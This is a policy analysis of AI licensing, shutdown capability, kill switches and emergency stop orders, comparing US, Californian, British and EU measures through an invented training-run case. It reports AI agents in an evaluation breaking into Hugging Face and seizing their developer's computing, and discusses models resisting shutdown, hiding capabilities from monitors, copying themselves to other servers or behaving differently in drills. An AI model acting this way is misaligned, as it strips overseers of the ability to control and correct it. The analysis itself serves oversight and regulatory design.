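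In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, described further problems with requiring approval. The regulated product is hard to define when developers keep changing it and other companies build on it, and nobody can give a sensible probability for many of the harms. Carpenter and Ezell didn't reject approval altogether, and they thought better testing and experience with lighter rules could make it more workable.

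### Permission to train and permission to release

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an influential early argument for licensing, Anderljung and colleagues noted that a licence to deploy a model widely would be closer to what other risky industries have. But they thought it might not be enough, since someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its release, so they suggested licensing development as well. They didn't think the systems of 2023 justified either licence, and would have reserved licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules couldn't control.

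In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released an outline for a federal AI law that would have made companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent body, which would run a licensing regime. Licences would have depended on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. The outline did not specify how large a model had to be to need a licence, or how long the body had to decide on an application.

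Later bills mostly impose requirements at release instead of before training. The senators' own 2025 bill, which Biometric Update covered, requires testing before deployment but no licence to train.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced, came closer to a full approval scheme. A new office in the Department of Commerce would have designed an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, which developers would have used before deployment. The office would have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024). Such a presumption removes much of the power that licensing normally gives the state, because the office would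 need a reason to refuse. Senator Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, compared the process to CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

The Romney bill required the office to issue mandatory standards for testing and reducing risks during training, and its definition of a developer included anyone who takes steps to start a large training run. But it did not require developers to get permission before starting. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

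Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act of July 2026 is even less like a licence. Developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the company wouldn't need the agency's approval or have to fix what the agency found, and that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the tests take longer than 21 days. In September Warner argued in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that the country can't wait for an incident and then work out how to respond, but his bill would let a company release a model even after alarming test results.

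Other lawmakers still focus on release. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell proposed independent audits to verify federal safeguards before developers release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The charter in the Sanders–Casar bill is the main federal exception, because a company would need it to build an advanced model, not only to sell one. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) sensibly lists controls on training as a separate regulatory gap from safety evidence before release.

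Requiring approval only at release is easier to design, because regulators have a model to test. But it lets companies train dangerous models and use them internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing.

### California's verification plan

California's government has gone further than most in proposing to supervise training itself. In November 2026, its Government Operations Agency published recommendations after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing through "all stages of model training, development, and deployment."

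Under a California proposal, the state would license inspectors, called independent verification organisations, but not training runs. The inspectors would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess each large developer continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The plan borrows the most useful part of licensing, which is putting the burden of proof on the company. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Rob Wiblin explains that companies would have to prove that they comply. If a company couldn't, a court could forbid it to develop models further until it did. A company could still begin a training run without permission, and the state would generally need a judge to halt it, although officials could order an immediate shutdown themselves if a catastrophe was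 imminent. But in the invented case, an inspector would probably have been inside the company before day 30, and the state would not have had to prove that safeguards were missing, because the company would have had to show that they were in place.

The plan would also give the state a new power over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share.

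The cap makes it easier to act early because it limits something a company can measure during the work. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a federal bill that would instead prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain guardrails exist, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Casar says the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also bans "AI building AI," according to Scripps News's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A regulator applying Khanna's rule before a run started would have to predict what the model could do.

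Deciding what counts as AI research is difficult. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their research as other work to stay under the cap. An AI agent that fixes a bug in training software might be doing AI research or ordinary maintenance, and a company near its limit would presumably call it maintenance. Also, because the cap applies to a share and not a total, a company that doubles its computing power can double its automated research without breaking the limit.

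Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer a softer approach. They would set thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks, then give companies that cross one incentives to move resources into safer work. This would do less damage if the thresholds were wrong, but a company that expected to win the race could decline the incentives.

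The legislature would have to pass all of this, and Wiblin notes that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra left out the cap when he listed the parts he welcomed. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses, or pass it by simple majority in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session ended. If companies sue, Wiblin thinks one of their most likely arguments is that the state is regulating activity outside its borders.

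### Objections to licensing

Perhaps the most serious problem is that nobody has agreed on what a safe model is or how to test for one. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024) examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and questioned whether regulators had the technical and institutional means to make them work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, depended on methods that did not yet exist.

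Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary federal testing of new models up to 30 days before release, but Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that it had become a licensing system in practice. By his account, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI then appeared to limit GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements, so officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. In August 2026, five Democratic senators sent a letter complaining about opaque standards, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* from Senator Warner's office.

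Ball's account is good evidence against giving officials a veto before they have written a standard. It is weaker evidence against requiring a licence to train, because the agency could start with safeguards that are fairly easy to check, such as whether the company can stop the run when an inspector asks. But a company with perfect safeguards can still train a dangerous model. Tests at set points during the run would help, but someone would still have to decide which results mean that the company must stop.

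A second worry is that licences protect big companies from competition. Fist and colleagues, who support some preparation for slowing AI research, want to avoid any regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. The cost of applying is probably minor for a $1 billion run. Delay matters more, because an established company can earn money from its existing products during a 90-day review, while a start-up may run out of money. A high licensing threshold and a firm review deadline would reduce the harm to competition but not remove it.

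The big companies might also capture the regulator, meaning that it comes to serve them instead of the public. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, observed that most researchers able to evaluate advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing that outside auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's plan addresses this pressure reasonably well. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence, and its advisers suggested that officials might assign auditors so that companies couldn't choose them. The shortage of qualified people would take much longer to fix.

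Anthropic has drafted a bill that would create a much narrower federal power. According to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware), independent evaluators would report imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce, which would then have to convince a federal judge to halt a release. This would limit the harm that a captured or incompetent agency could do by refusing permission. But the company could go ahead with the release whenever the evidence was unclear, which is the situation licensing exists to deal with.

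Computation thresholds become outdated as developers find ways to do more with less computation. Suppose the operations needed for a given capability halve every year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train now would take 3 × 10^25 in two years and no longer need a licence under a 10^26 rule. Under both the Romney bill and the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, an agency could not change the threshold without the approval of Congress, which often acts slowly.

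An expert group that advised California in 2025 proposed combining computation with other factors, such as benchmark results and the number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. That combination makes sense for rules about release, but a model has no benchmark results or users before training. A licence to train will therefore probably have to rely on a computation threshold, which an agency would be free to lower.

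Finally, a reckless developer might not apply for a licence. The Romney bill would have made data centres report to the government if their theoretical capacity reached 10^20 operations a second, enough to complete a 10^26-operation run in about 12 days. The invented run averages about 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second, so a data centre well below that threshold could complete it. A licensing law needs a lower reporting threshold or some other way of finding large runs. Such a law would also do very little about a developer that trains abroad.

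### What a licence would change on day 30

In the invented case, the cost of a review depends mostly on whether the chips are used in the meantime. If they sit idle at $10 million a day, a 30-day review costs $300 million, as much as the company had spent when the employee came forward. A 90-day review costs $900 million and nearly doubles the price of the run. But a company that knew about the requirement would apply while it was still preparing its data and use the chips for something else, so the review might waste very little computing.

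The delay could still put a developer at a disadvantage. With a 90-day wait, a 100-day training run finishes on day 190. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double about every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity, so a developer could fall well behind in three months if its competitors keep training. The disadvantage is smaller if every competitor needs a licence too, except against developers in other countries.

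If the company did apply and claimed to have the safeguards, the employee's documents would be evidence that it had lied to get its licence or had broken the licence's conditions. The agency could demand an explanation and begin to suspend the licence, but it would have to show that the documents were accurate.

If the company never applied for a licence, the authorities hardly need the documents. The agency's own records show that there is no licence, and chip contracts and electricity bills can show the size of the training run. The company's best defence would again be that it planned to stop below 10^26 operations. Proving that the safeguards were there all along would not be a defence, because the company broke the law by starting without a licence. If it refuses to stop, however, the state still needs an enforceable order.

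## Requiring developers and data centres to be able to shut down

A judge or an agency can order the company in the invented case to stop training, but the order is useful only if someone can carry it out. An engineer has to halt the job on thousands of chips, prevent any automatic process from restarting it, and find every other running copy of the model. If nobody at the company has practised this, the shutdown could take days, and the company could break the order without meaning to.

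A law can require shutdown capability, which is the tested ability to halt training and shut down every copy of a model that the developer controls. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that President Trump hinted in September 2026 that such controls exist, saying that we "always have something to stop them."

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the agents also took control of "a large part of OpenAI" and its computing infrastructure. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) gave a narrower account,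 in which the agents took over the cluster running their evaluation. Even on the narrower account, a developer shouldn't rely on an off switch that its own model can reach over the network.

### What SB 1047 meant by a full shutdown

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to shut down covered models. Its final text defined a "full shutdown" as ceasing to train a covered model and to operate the model and all derivatives of it that the developer controlled.

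Halting training isn't always enough, because engineers often load a saved copy of a half-trained model to test it, and that copy keeps working after the training run stops. The bill's definition of a derivative included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, such as a program that lets the model browse the web. Read literally, however, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a developer could have argued that a cheaply modified copy was exempt. A court might well have rejected that argument, since the copy would still contain most of the original model.

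The duty did not cover copies that other people held. An earlier draft listed "a covered model" without specifying who had to control it, which worried programmers who download and modify published models. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) assured them that those models would not contain a permanent kill switch, and the final text limited the duty to models under the developer's control. This limit was sensible because a developer can't switch off a file on a stranger's computer, so requiring it would in effect have banned publishing a model's weights.

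The bill required the developer to have this capability before training began, when testing it is much cheaper. A failed drill on a small trial run costs very little, while stopping the invented run for an hour costs about $400,000. But the bill required only that the developer be able to shut down "promptly", with no time limit, and it did not explicitly require a drill. Outside auditors would have checked compliance once a year, so a 100-day run could have started and finished between two audits.

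The developer also had to describe in its safety protocol the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. A useful condition is one that an outsider can check, such as the theft of a saved copy of the model or a failed test at a set point in the training run. Because the developer had to follow its protocol as written, carrying on after a listed event would have broken the law, so a cautious lawyer would have kept the list short. The bill did not require any conditions for restarting, so a developer could have shut down for a few hours and then resumed.

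A developer shutting down a model had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This requirement matters for a model that hospitals or power companies already use, because switching it off could hurt people. It should rarely delay stopping a training run, since nobody depends on an unfinished model. The main physical risk is to the electricity grid, which can become unstable if a very large data centre suddenly stops drawing power. Engineers can avoid this by winding the job down over several minutes.

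### A second switch at the data centre

Many AI companies rent chips from cloud providers. SB 1047 placed separate duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster", meaning connected machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

The California Legislature required the operator to collect the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. If the customer came back for another large job, the operator had to check all this again. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. In the June draft, this duty covered only the training of covered models, but the legislature widened it over the summer.

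A data centre's ability to shut down a run matters most when the developer refuses to stop. If only the developer can shut it down, the state has to persuade or punish the developer while the run continues. A cloud provider can end the developer's access without help from the developer's engineers. The provider may also be able to act when the developer wants to stop but has lost control of its machines.

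But a provider has financial reasons to hesitate. If the invented company rents all its computing, the remaining 70 days would bring the provider $700 million, and some of the biggest providers own stakes in the AI companies they supply. The maximum penalty for a provider's first violation was $50,000, about seven minutes of the run's computing costs. The limit for a series of related violations was $10 million, or one day of those costs.

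The bill also didn't specify when the operator had to use its shutdown switch. An operator that cut off a customer just because the attorney general asked might have been sued for breach of contract, so it would probably have waited for a court order. A better law would name the orders that an operator must obey and protect it from liability for obeying them.

A bigger problem is that the duties applied only to an operator with a customer. If a developer trained in its own data centre, there was no outside operator who could shut the run down. Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, own much of the hardware they use. The capacity threshold was also too high, as in the Romney bill. A data centre built just for the hypothetical training run could fall well below it and have none of these duties.

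### California's containment protocols

Newsom has since returned to the idea he vetoed. His September 2026 order asked state agencies how to require a kill switch (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations that followed in November would require "verified risk-containment protocols", according to the Governor of California.

The developer would prepare a protocol with its cloud providers for halting training, disabling AI agents that are acting on their own, and restricting access to systems, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. This improves on SB 1047, which gave developers and operators separate duties and did not require them to plan together. The developer would be mainly responsible for containing a problem. State officials would step in only if the danger was grave and the company couldn't or wouldn't act.

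Independent technical organisations would periodically test the procedures to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Wiblin describes the aim as kill switches that a company's own AIs can't compromise. California Governor Newsom had already signed two laws that could help supply the testers. He describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations and AB 1405 as a state registry of AI auditors. The legislature would still have to make the tests compulsory.

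These tests would be better at finding faults in a company's procedures than at proving a model is controllable. An inspector can time how long engineers take to stop a job and check whether the model has passwords that would let it interfere. But a model that shuts down normally in a drill might behave differently in a real emergency, especially if it can tell it's in a drill. The safest switch is therefore one that works however the model behaves, such as a control that cuts the power or the network and that no AI system can operate.

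### Pausing a run, saving its state and deleting the weights

An order to "shut down" could mean several things, with very different consequences. One is a pause, which stops the calculations. Before pausing, the company should save the training run's state, which is everything the training program needs to continue from the same point. This includes the weights, the program's position in the training data, and usually two running averages for each weight that help determine its next adjustment. The weights alone are enough to use the model, but resuming training smoothly requires the rest.

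If the company has a recent save, even cutting the power without warning loses only the work done since then.

Suppose the authorities stop the hypothetical training run on day 30 and discover two weeks later that the employee's documents were out of date. If the hardware sits idle during the pause, the company loses $10 million a day for 14 days, or $140 million. The table also includes the cost of repeating any lost work.

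| What happened on day 30 | Total extra cost | Delay to the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| The company saved the state, then paused | $140 million | 14 days |
| Someone cut the power a day after the last save | $150 million | 15 days |
| Someone cut the power and no saved state existed | $440 million | 44 days |
| The company deleted the weights and every saved copy | $440 million | 44 days |

The $140 million is close to a worst case, because the company could use the chips for other work during the pause, such as answering its existing customers' requests, as long as the order covered only this run. Lost training is harder to recover. Without a saved copy of the partly trained model, the company has to repeat 30 days of computing at a cost of $300 million, as it would if ordered to delete the model. A law that requires developers to be able to shut down should therefore also require regular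 saves, and an order should give the company time to make one last save unless the danger is immediate.

If a company pauses training and saves the model, the state can correct a mistake by letting training resume. Deleting every copy is irreversible and destroys evidence, because investigators might need to test the half-trained model to find out whether it was dangerous. The Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models in a few cases about misused data, but it was not acting on a prediction about an unfinished model.

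The case for deletion is that someone can still steal a saved model or use it in secret. If the model has a trillion weights, and the company stores each one and its two running averages as four-byte numbers, the saved state is 12 terabytes, small enough for one large hard drive. On day 30, a reasonable compromise would be to encrypt the saved state and split the key between the company and an inspector, so that neither could use it alone. The authorities could delete it later if they proved their case. According to UA.News, California's November recommendations would have officials choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and that rule would usually favour encryption over deletion.

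### Confirming that the run has stopped

An inspector would probably start with the data centre's records. SB 1047 would have required cloud operators to log the date, time and internet address of each access or administrative action by a large customer. Operators would also have had to keep appropriate records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request. The logs could show that someone ended the training job and whether anyone later started a similar one. But a company might alter its own logs, so the inspector would also need physical evidence.

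Electricity use is the easiest to check, because a chip uses far more power when training a model than when idle. If the power drops sharply and stays low, the run has almost certainly stopped at that site. Checking is harder if the company is using the chips for other permitted work. The inspector would then have to look at the traffic between chips, since thousands of chips training one model usually exchange updates at regular intervals. Some newer training methods have the model produce many answers and then learn from them, which can look a lot like serving customers.

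The inspector could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the saved state, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. When the run resumed on day 44, the inspector could confirm that the company was starting from the same file. This wouldn't prove that nobody had trained a second copy elsewhere. But the company would still have 70 days of computing to do, so if it had a finished model by day 100, it would have to explain how.

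The technology for more reliable checks is immature. In 2026 Fist and colleagues still listed AI verification among the technologies whose development the government should speed up, though they wanted it for agreements between parties that distrust each other. A domestic inspector has an easier job, because the law can let them enter the building, question staff and look at the machines.

### Copies, multiple sites and moves abroad

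According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. On day 30 the invented company has not published anything, so an order could still cover every copy of its model unless someone has stolen one.

Training across several sites is a more immediate problem. Suppose the company divides the run equally between four cloud providers. Each would run only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, under the 10^26 threshold, and might reasonably conclude that its customer isn't training a covered model. If the state then orders only one provider to cut the company off, the other three can finish the remaining 70 days of work in about 93 days. The state would need to find all four providers, which is much easier if the law requires the developer to list every site before training starts. Under SB 1047, machines counted as one cluster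 only if fast data-centre networking connected them, so a company could have argued that its separate buildings were separate clusters, each below the capacity threshold.

Moving a run abroad is easier than moving a company. Copying the 12-terabyte saved state to a data centre in another country would take less than three hours over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The company would still need enough suitable chips there, and those are hard to find at short notice. Wiblin argues that the leading developers couldn't move all their researchers out of California within a few months, and that the state's laws can, with some limits, cover companies that do business there. California could therefore still act against a company that continued the run overseas, but it would have no practical way to make a foreign data centre turn off the machines.

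## Emergency stop orders issued by an agency

A company that can shut down its training run may still refuse to. An agency that can issue stop orders could command it to stop on the day the employee hands over the documents, without first persuading a judge. The drawback is that the company may have to stop before it has had a chance to respond.

No American law written for AI lets an agency issue an emergency order to stop a training run. Several bills from 2026 would create something like this power, and mine inspectors and nuclear regulators have had similar powers for decades.

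### Choices in drafting the power

The trigger, meaning what an official must find before signing an order, matters most. A law can require that something has already gone wrong, such as a model escaping its developer's control. It can require a danger, which the official has to predict. Or it can require only that the company broke a specific rule. In the invented case, nothing has gone wrong yet and nobody knows what the finished model will do, but an inspector could probably confirm within days that a safeguard is missing. So the authorities could act on day 30 under the third kind of law, but might not be able to under the other two.

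The law also has to set how much evidence the official needs. Gathering enough to satisfy a court takes too long in an emergency, so legislatures usually accept less if the agency backs up its decision later. They also have to decide who can sign the order. A field inspector can act within minutes but might halt a $1 billion project through inexperience. A cabinet secretary will probably take more care but is slower to reach and easier for the company to lobby.

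A mistaken order does less damage if it is narrow. If it covers only one training run, the company can use the chips for something else. An expiry date also helps, because the agency has to bring better evidence to extend the order, instead of leaving the company to prove its innocence. An early hearing matters just as much. If the chips sit idle, a company that stops on day 30 and gets its hearing on day 60 has lost $300 million by then.

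Someone has to bear the cost of a wrongful stop order. Making the state pay would encourage officials to check their facts, but it might also deter them from acting at all, since a mistaken 14-day halt could cost $140 million, which may be more than the agency's annual budget.

### Mines, reactors and British stop notices

Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an individual inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to withdraw everyone from the affected part of the mine, except people such as those fixing the problem. The others can't return until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. The inspector doesn't have to show that the operator broke a rule. The operator has 30 days to ask an independent commission to cancel the order, but it stays in effect in the meantime.

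An imminent danger is a condition that one could reasonably expect to cause death or serious physical harm before the operator can correct it. This is a good test because it compares how soon the harm could occur with how long the repair would take. Suppose the invented company has left its model's weights poorly protected and needs three weeks to secure them. An official could argue that a thief might steal them before then. If the company has only left a section out of its safety protocol, there is no emergency, because it can write the section that afternoon.

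Mine inspectors can also order a withdrawal without predicting harm. When they find an ordinary violation, they set a deadline for fixing it, and if the operator misses the deadline without good reason, they order people out of the area. An AI agency could similarly give the company until day 35 to install the missing safeguards and halt the run only if the company missed that deadline. A company that installed them by then would lose no computing time.

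The operator must pay miners idled by an order for the rest of their shift and up to four hours of the next one, even if the order was wrong. The Act doesn't compensate the operator.

Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 2.202, a company licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally has 20 days to answer an order and demand a hearing before the order takes effect. The commission can make the order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful, but it has to give reasons. The company can then ask a hearing officer to suspend the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error." The commission's staff have five days to reply. This separates the quick decision about whether the company must stop now from the slower one about whether it did anything wrong, and an AI law should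 do the same.

In March 1987 the commission received a report that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. It investigated for a week, concluded that the report was true, and ordered the plant to shut down, although no accident had happened. In the invented case, the agency could also reasonably take a week to make sure that the employee's documents are genuine, since the company would complete only another 7 percent of its run in that time.

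Britain's Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008 lets ministers give certain regulators the power to serve stop notices, which ban a business from carrying on an activity until it has taken the steps listed in the notice. The regulator must reasonably believe that the activity is causing, or poses a significant risk of causing, serious harm to human health, the environment or consumers' finances, and that it involves or is likely to involve a criminal offence. Once the business has taken the steps, it can apply for a certificate that lifts the notice, and the regulator has 14 days to decide.

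The British rule is unusual because it requires a compensation scheme, although ministers can limit which cases and losses it covers. Under England's environmental rules, a business can recover its losses if, for example, a tribunal overturns the notice and finds that serving it was unreasonable. A regulator that made an honest and reasonable mistake may owe nothing. If the invented company's documents looked authentic and the regulator had checked them sensibly, the company would probably bear its own loss.

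Stop notices are a poor fit for AI in that they depend on an underlying offence, and ignoring a notice is itself a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A government that wanted to avoid criminal law would have to enforce its orders through civil penalties or a court order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) shut down AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee. Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in January, wanted the outgoing Congress to pass it.

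Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

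- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary could then order any action proportionate to the incident. The bill's examples include stopping inference (running the model to produce answers), cutting off users and shutting the system down, but not stopping training. DHS could argue that halting a training run is proportionate when the incident happened during training, but a company with $700 million of computing still to do would have good reason to dispute that.

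A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or some other forensic review. Because the weights would survive, training could resume if the order turned out to be mistaken.

The company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary for reconsideration. The petition would not suspend the order, and it would count as refused if the secretary did not decide within five days. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no deadline for the court, and it does not provide for compensation.

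DHS could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it violated the emergency provisions, twice the computing cost of the hypothetical run. Other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. DHS would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty. It could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue even before a violation occurred.

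### Whether the Kill Switch Act could reach an unreleased model

Lieu and Moran's bill would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offers that system to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast took this to mean that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties.

The bill can also be read more broadly, because release and revenue determine which companies it covers, but its definition of a covered system depends only on computing costs. If the invented company already sold another large model that earned billions, DHS could argue that the company was covered and that the half-trained model became a covered system on about day 10, when its computing costs passed $100 million. The company would reply that the bill refers to the same system throughout, so selling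 one model doesn't give DHS authority over another that isn't on sale. Neither reading is obviously wrong, but under both, the bill wouldn't cover a start-up with no products, however dangerous its first model was.

DHS would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so it could try to drop the condition about third parties. A court might decide that this went beyond updating. The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle, and DHS would have no comparable power to change it.

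An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal evaluation of hacking ability and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical attack would not appear to trigger the emergency power. The gap is embarrassing because the sponsors cited the attack as a reason for the bill.

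DHS could reasonably answer that a model breaking into another company's servers has left the controlled environment, so its conduct is no longer red-teaming. The developer could still claim the conduct was "other structured testing," a phrase the bill doesn't define. Congress could settle the matter by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

Ordinary training isn't testing, so if the half-trained model blocked an engineer's attempt to pause the run, that would probably count as an incident. On day 30 of the invented case, however, no incident has occurred, so DHS could not issue an emergency order even if the employee's documents were entirely accurate. It could seek the smaller penalty if the company lacked a required shutdown capability, but the company could avoid that penalty if the fault counted as a technical defect and it fixed the defect within 30 days of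 discovery.

### California, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

California's recommendations of November 2026 would let the state act before an incident. The Governor proposes authority to order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency." Officials could use it without a judge's approval only if a catastrophe was imminent and the company couldn't or wouldn't contain it. On day 30, officials might be able to demand better protection for the model's weights, but they would struggle to show that a partly trained model was about to cause a catastrophe.

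House members Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) outlined the SAFE AI Act the day after California published its plan. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. In the announcement, the three members promise due process but give no expiry date or hearing deadline.

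By early December the sponsors had a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Secretary of Commerce's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. During those 18 months, the secretary could halt a model for being dangerous before the government had set standards for what is safe enough. Some gap is reasonable, since writing safety standards takes time and an emergency may happen before they are ready.

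The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would require frameworks and outside assessments, also includes an emergency power, with a more detailed procedure. Representative Lori Trahan (D-MA), its co-author, has since revised the bill. The July House version would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model's development as well as its release or internal use. An order could cover all or part of that activity, and could depend on whether the company has installed a particular safeguard. The secretary could therefore forbid the invented company to continue training until it had secured the weights.

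The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding to renew it. Every order must state the conditions for ending it. The company can demand an expedited hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge the order in federal court. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations are crimes.

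| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) | California's recommendations | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident has happened | Imminent catastrophic risk | An emergency | Serious and immediate danger |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials | Secretary of Commerce, in the December draft |
| Does it cover training? | Not explicitly | Yes | Not explicitly, in the governor's summary | Not explicitly, in the November announcement |
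| Expiry | None | 45 days, or 90 for a final order | None in the governor's list of proposals | None in the November announcement |
| Review | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days, then appeals court | Expedited hearing, then federal court | No deadline in the governor's list of proposals | No deadline in the November announcement |

Even the FRONTIER Act might not work on day 30. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the invented model has used only 3 × 10^25, so the company could claim that there is no frontier model to restrict. This argument should fail, because a power to suspend a model's development would be almost pointless if it began only when development was nearly over. The drafters could have prevented the argument by explicitly covering planned runs.

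The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths. Read literally, this means the risk must exist now, but the deaths could be years away. That reading would help the authorities in the invented case, although a judge might think it made the word "imminent" meaningless.

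### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has already enacted a similar power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider offers there legally binding.

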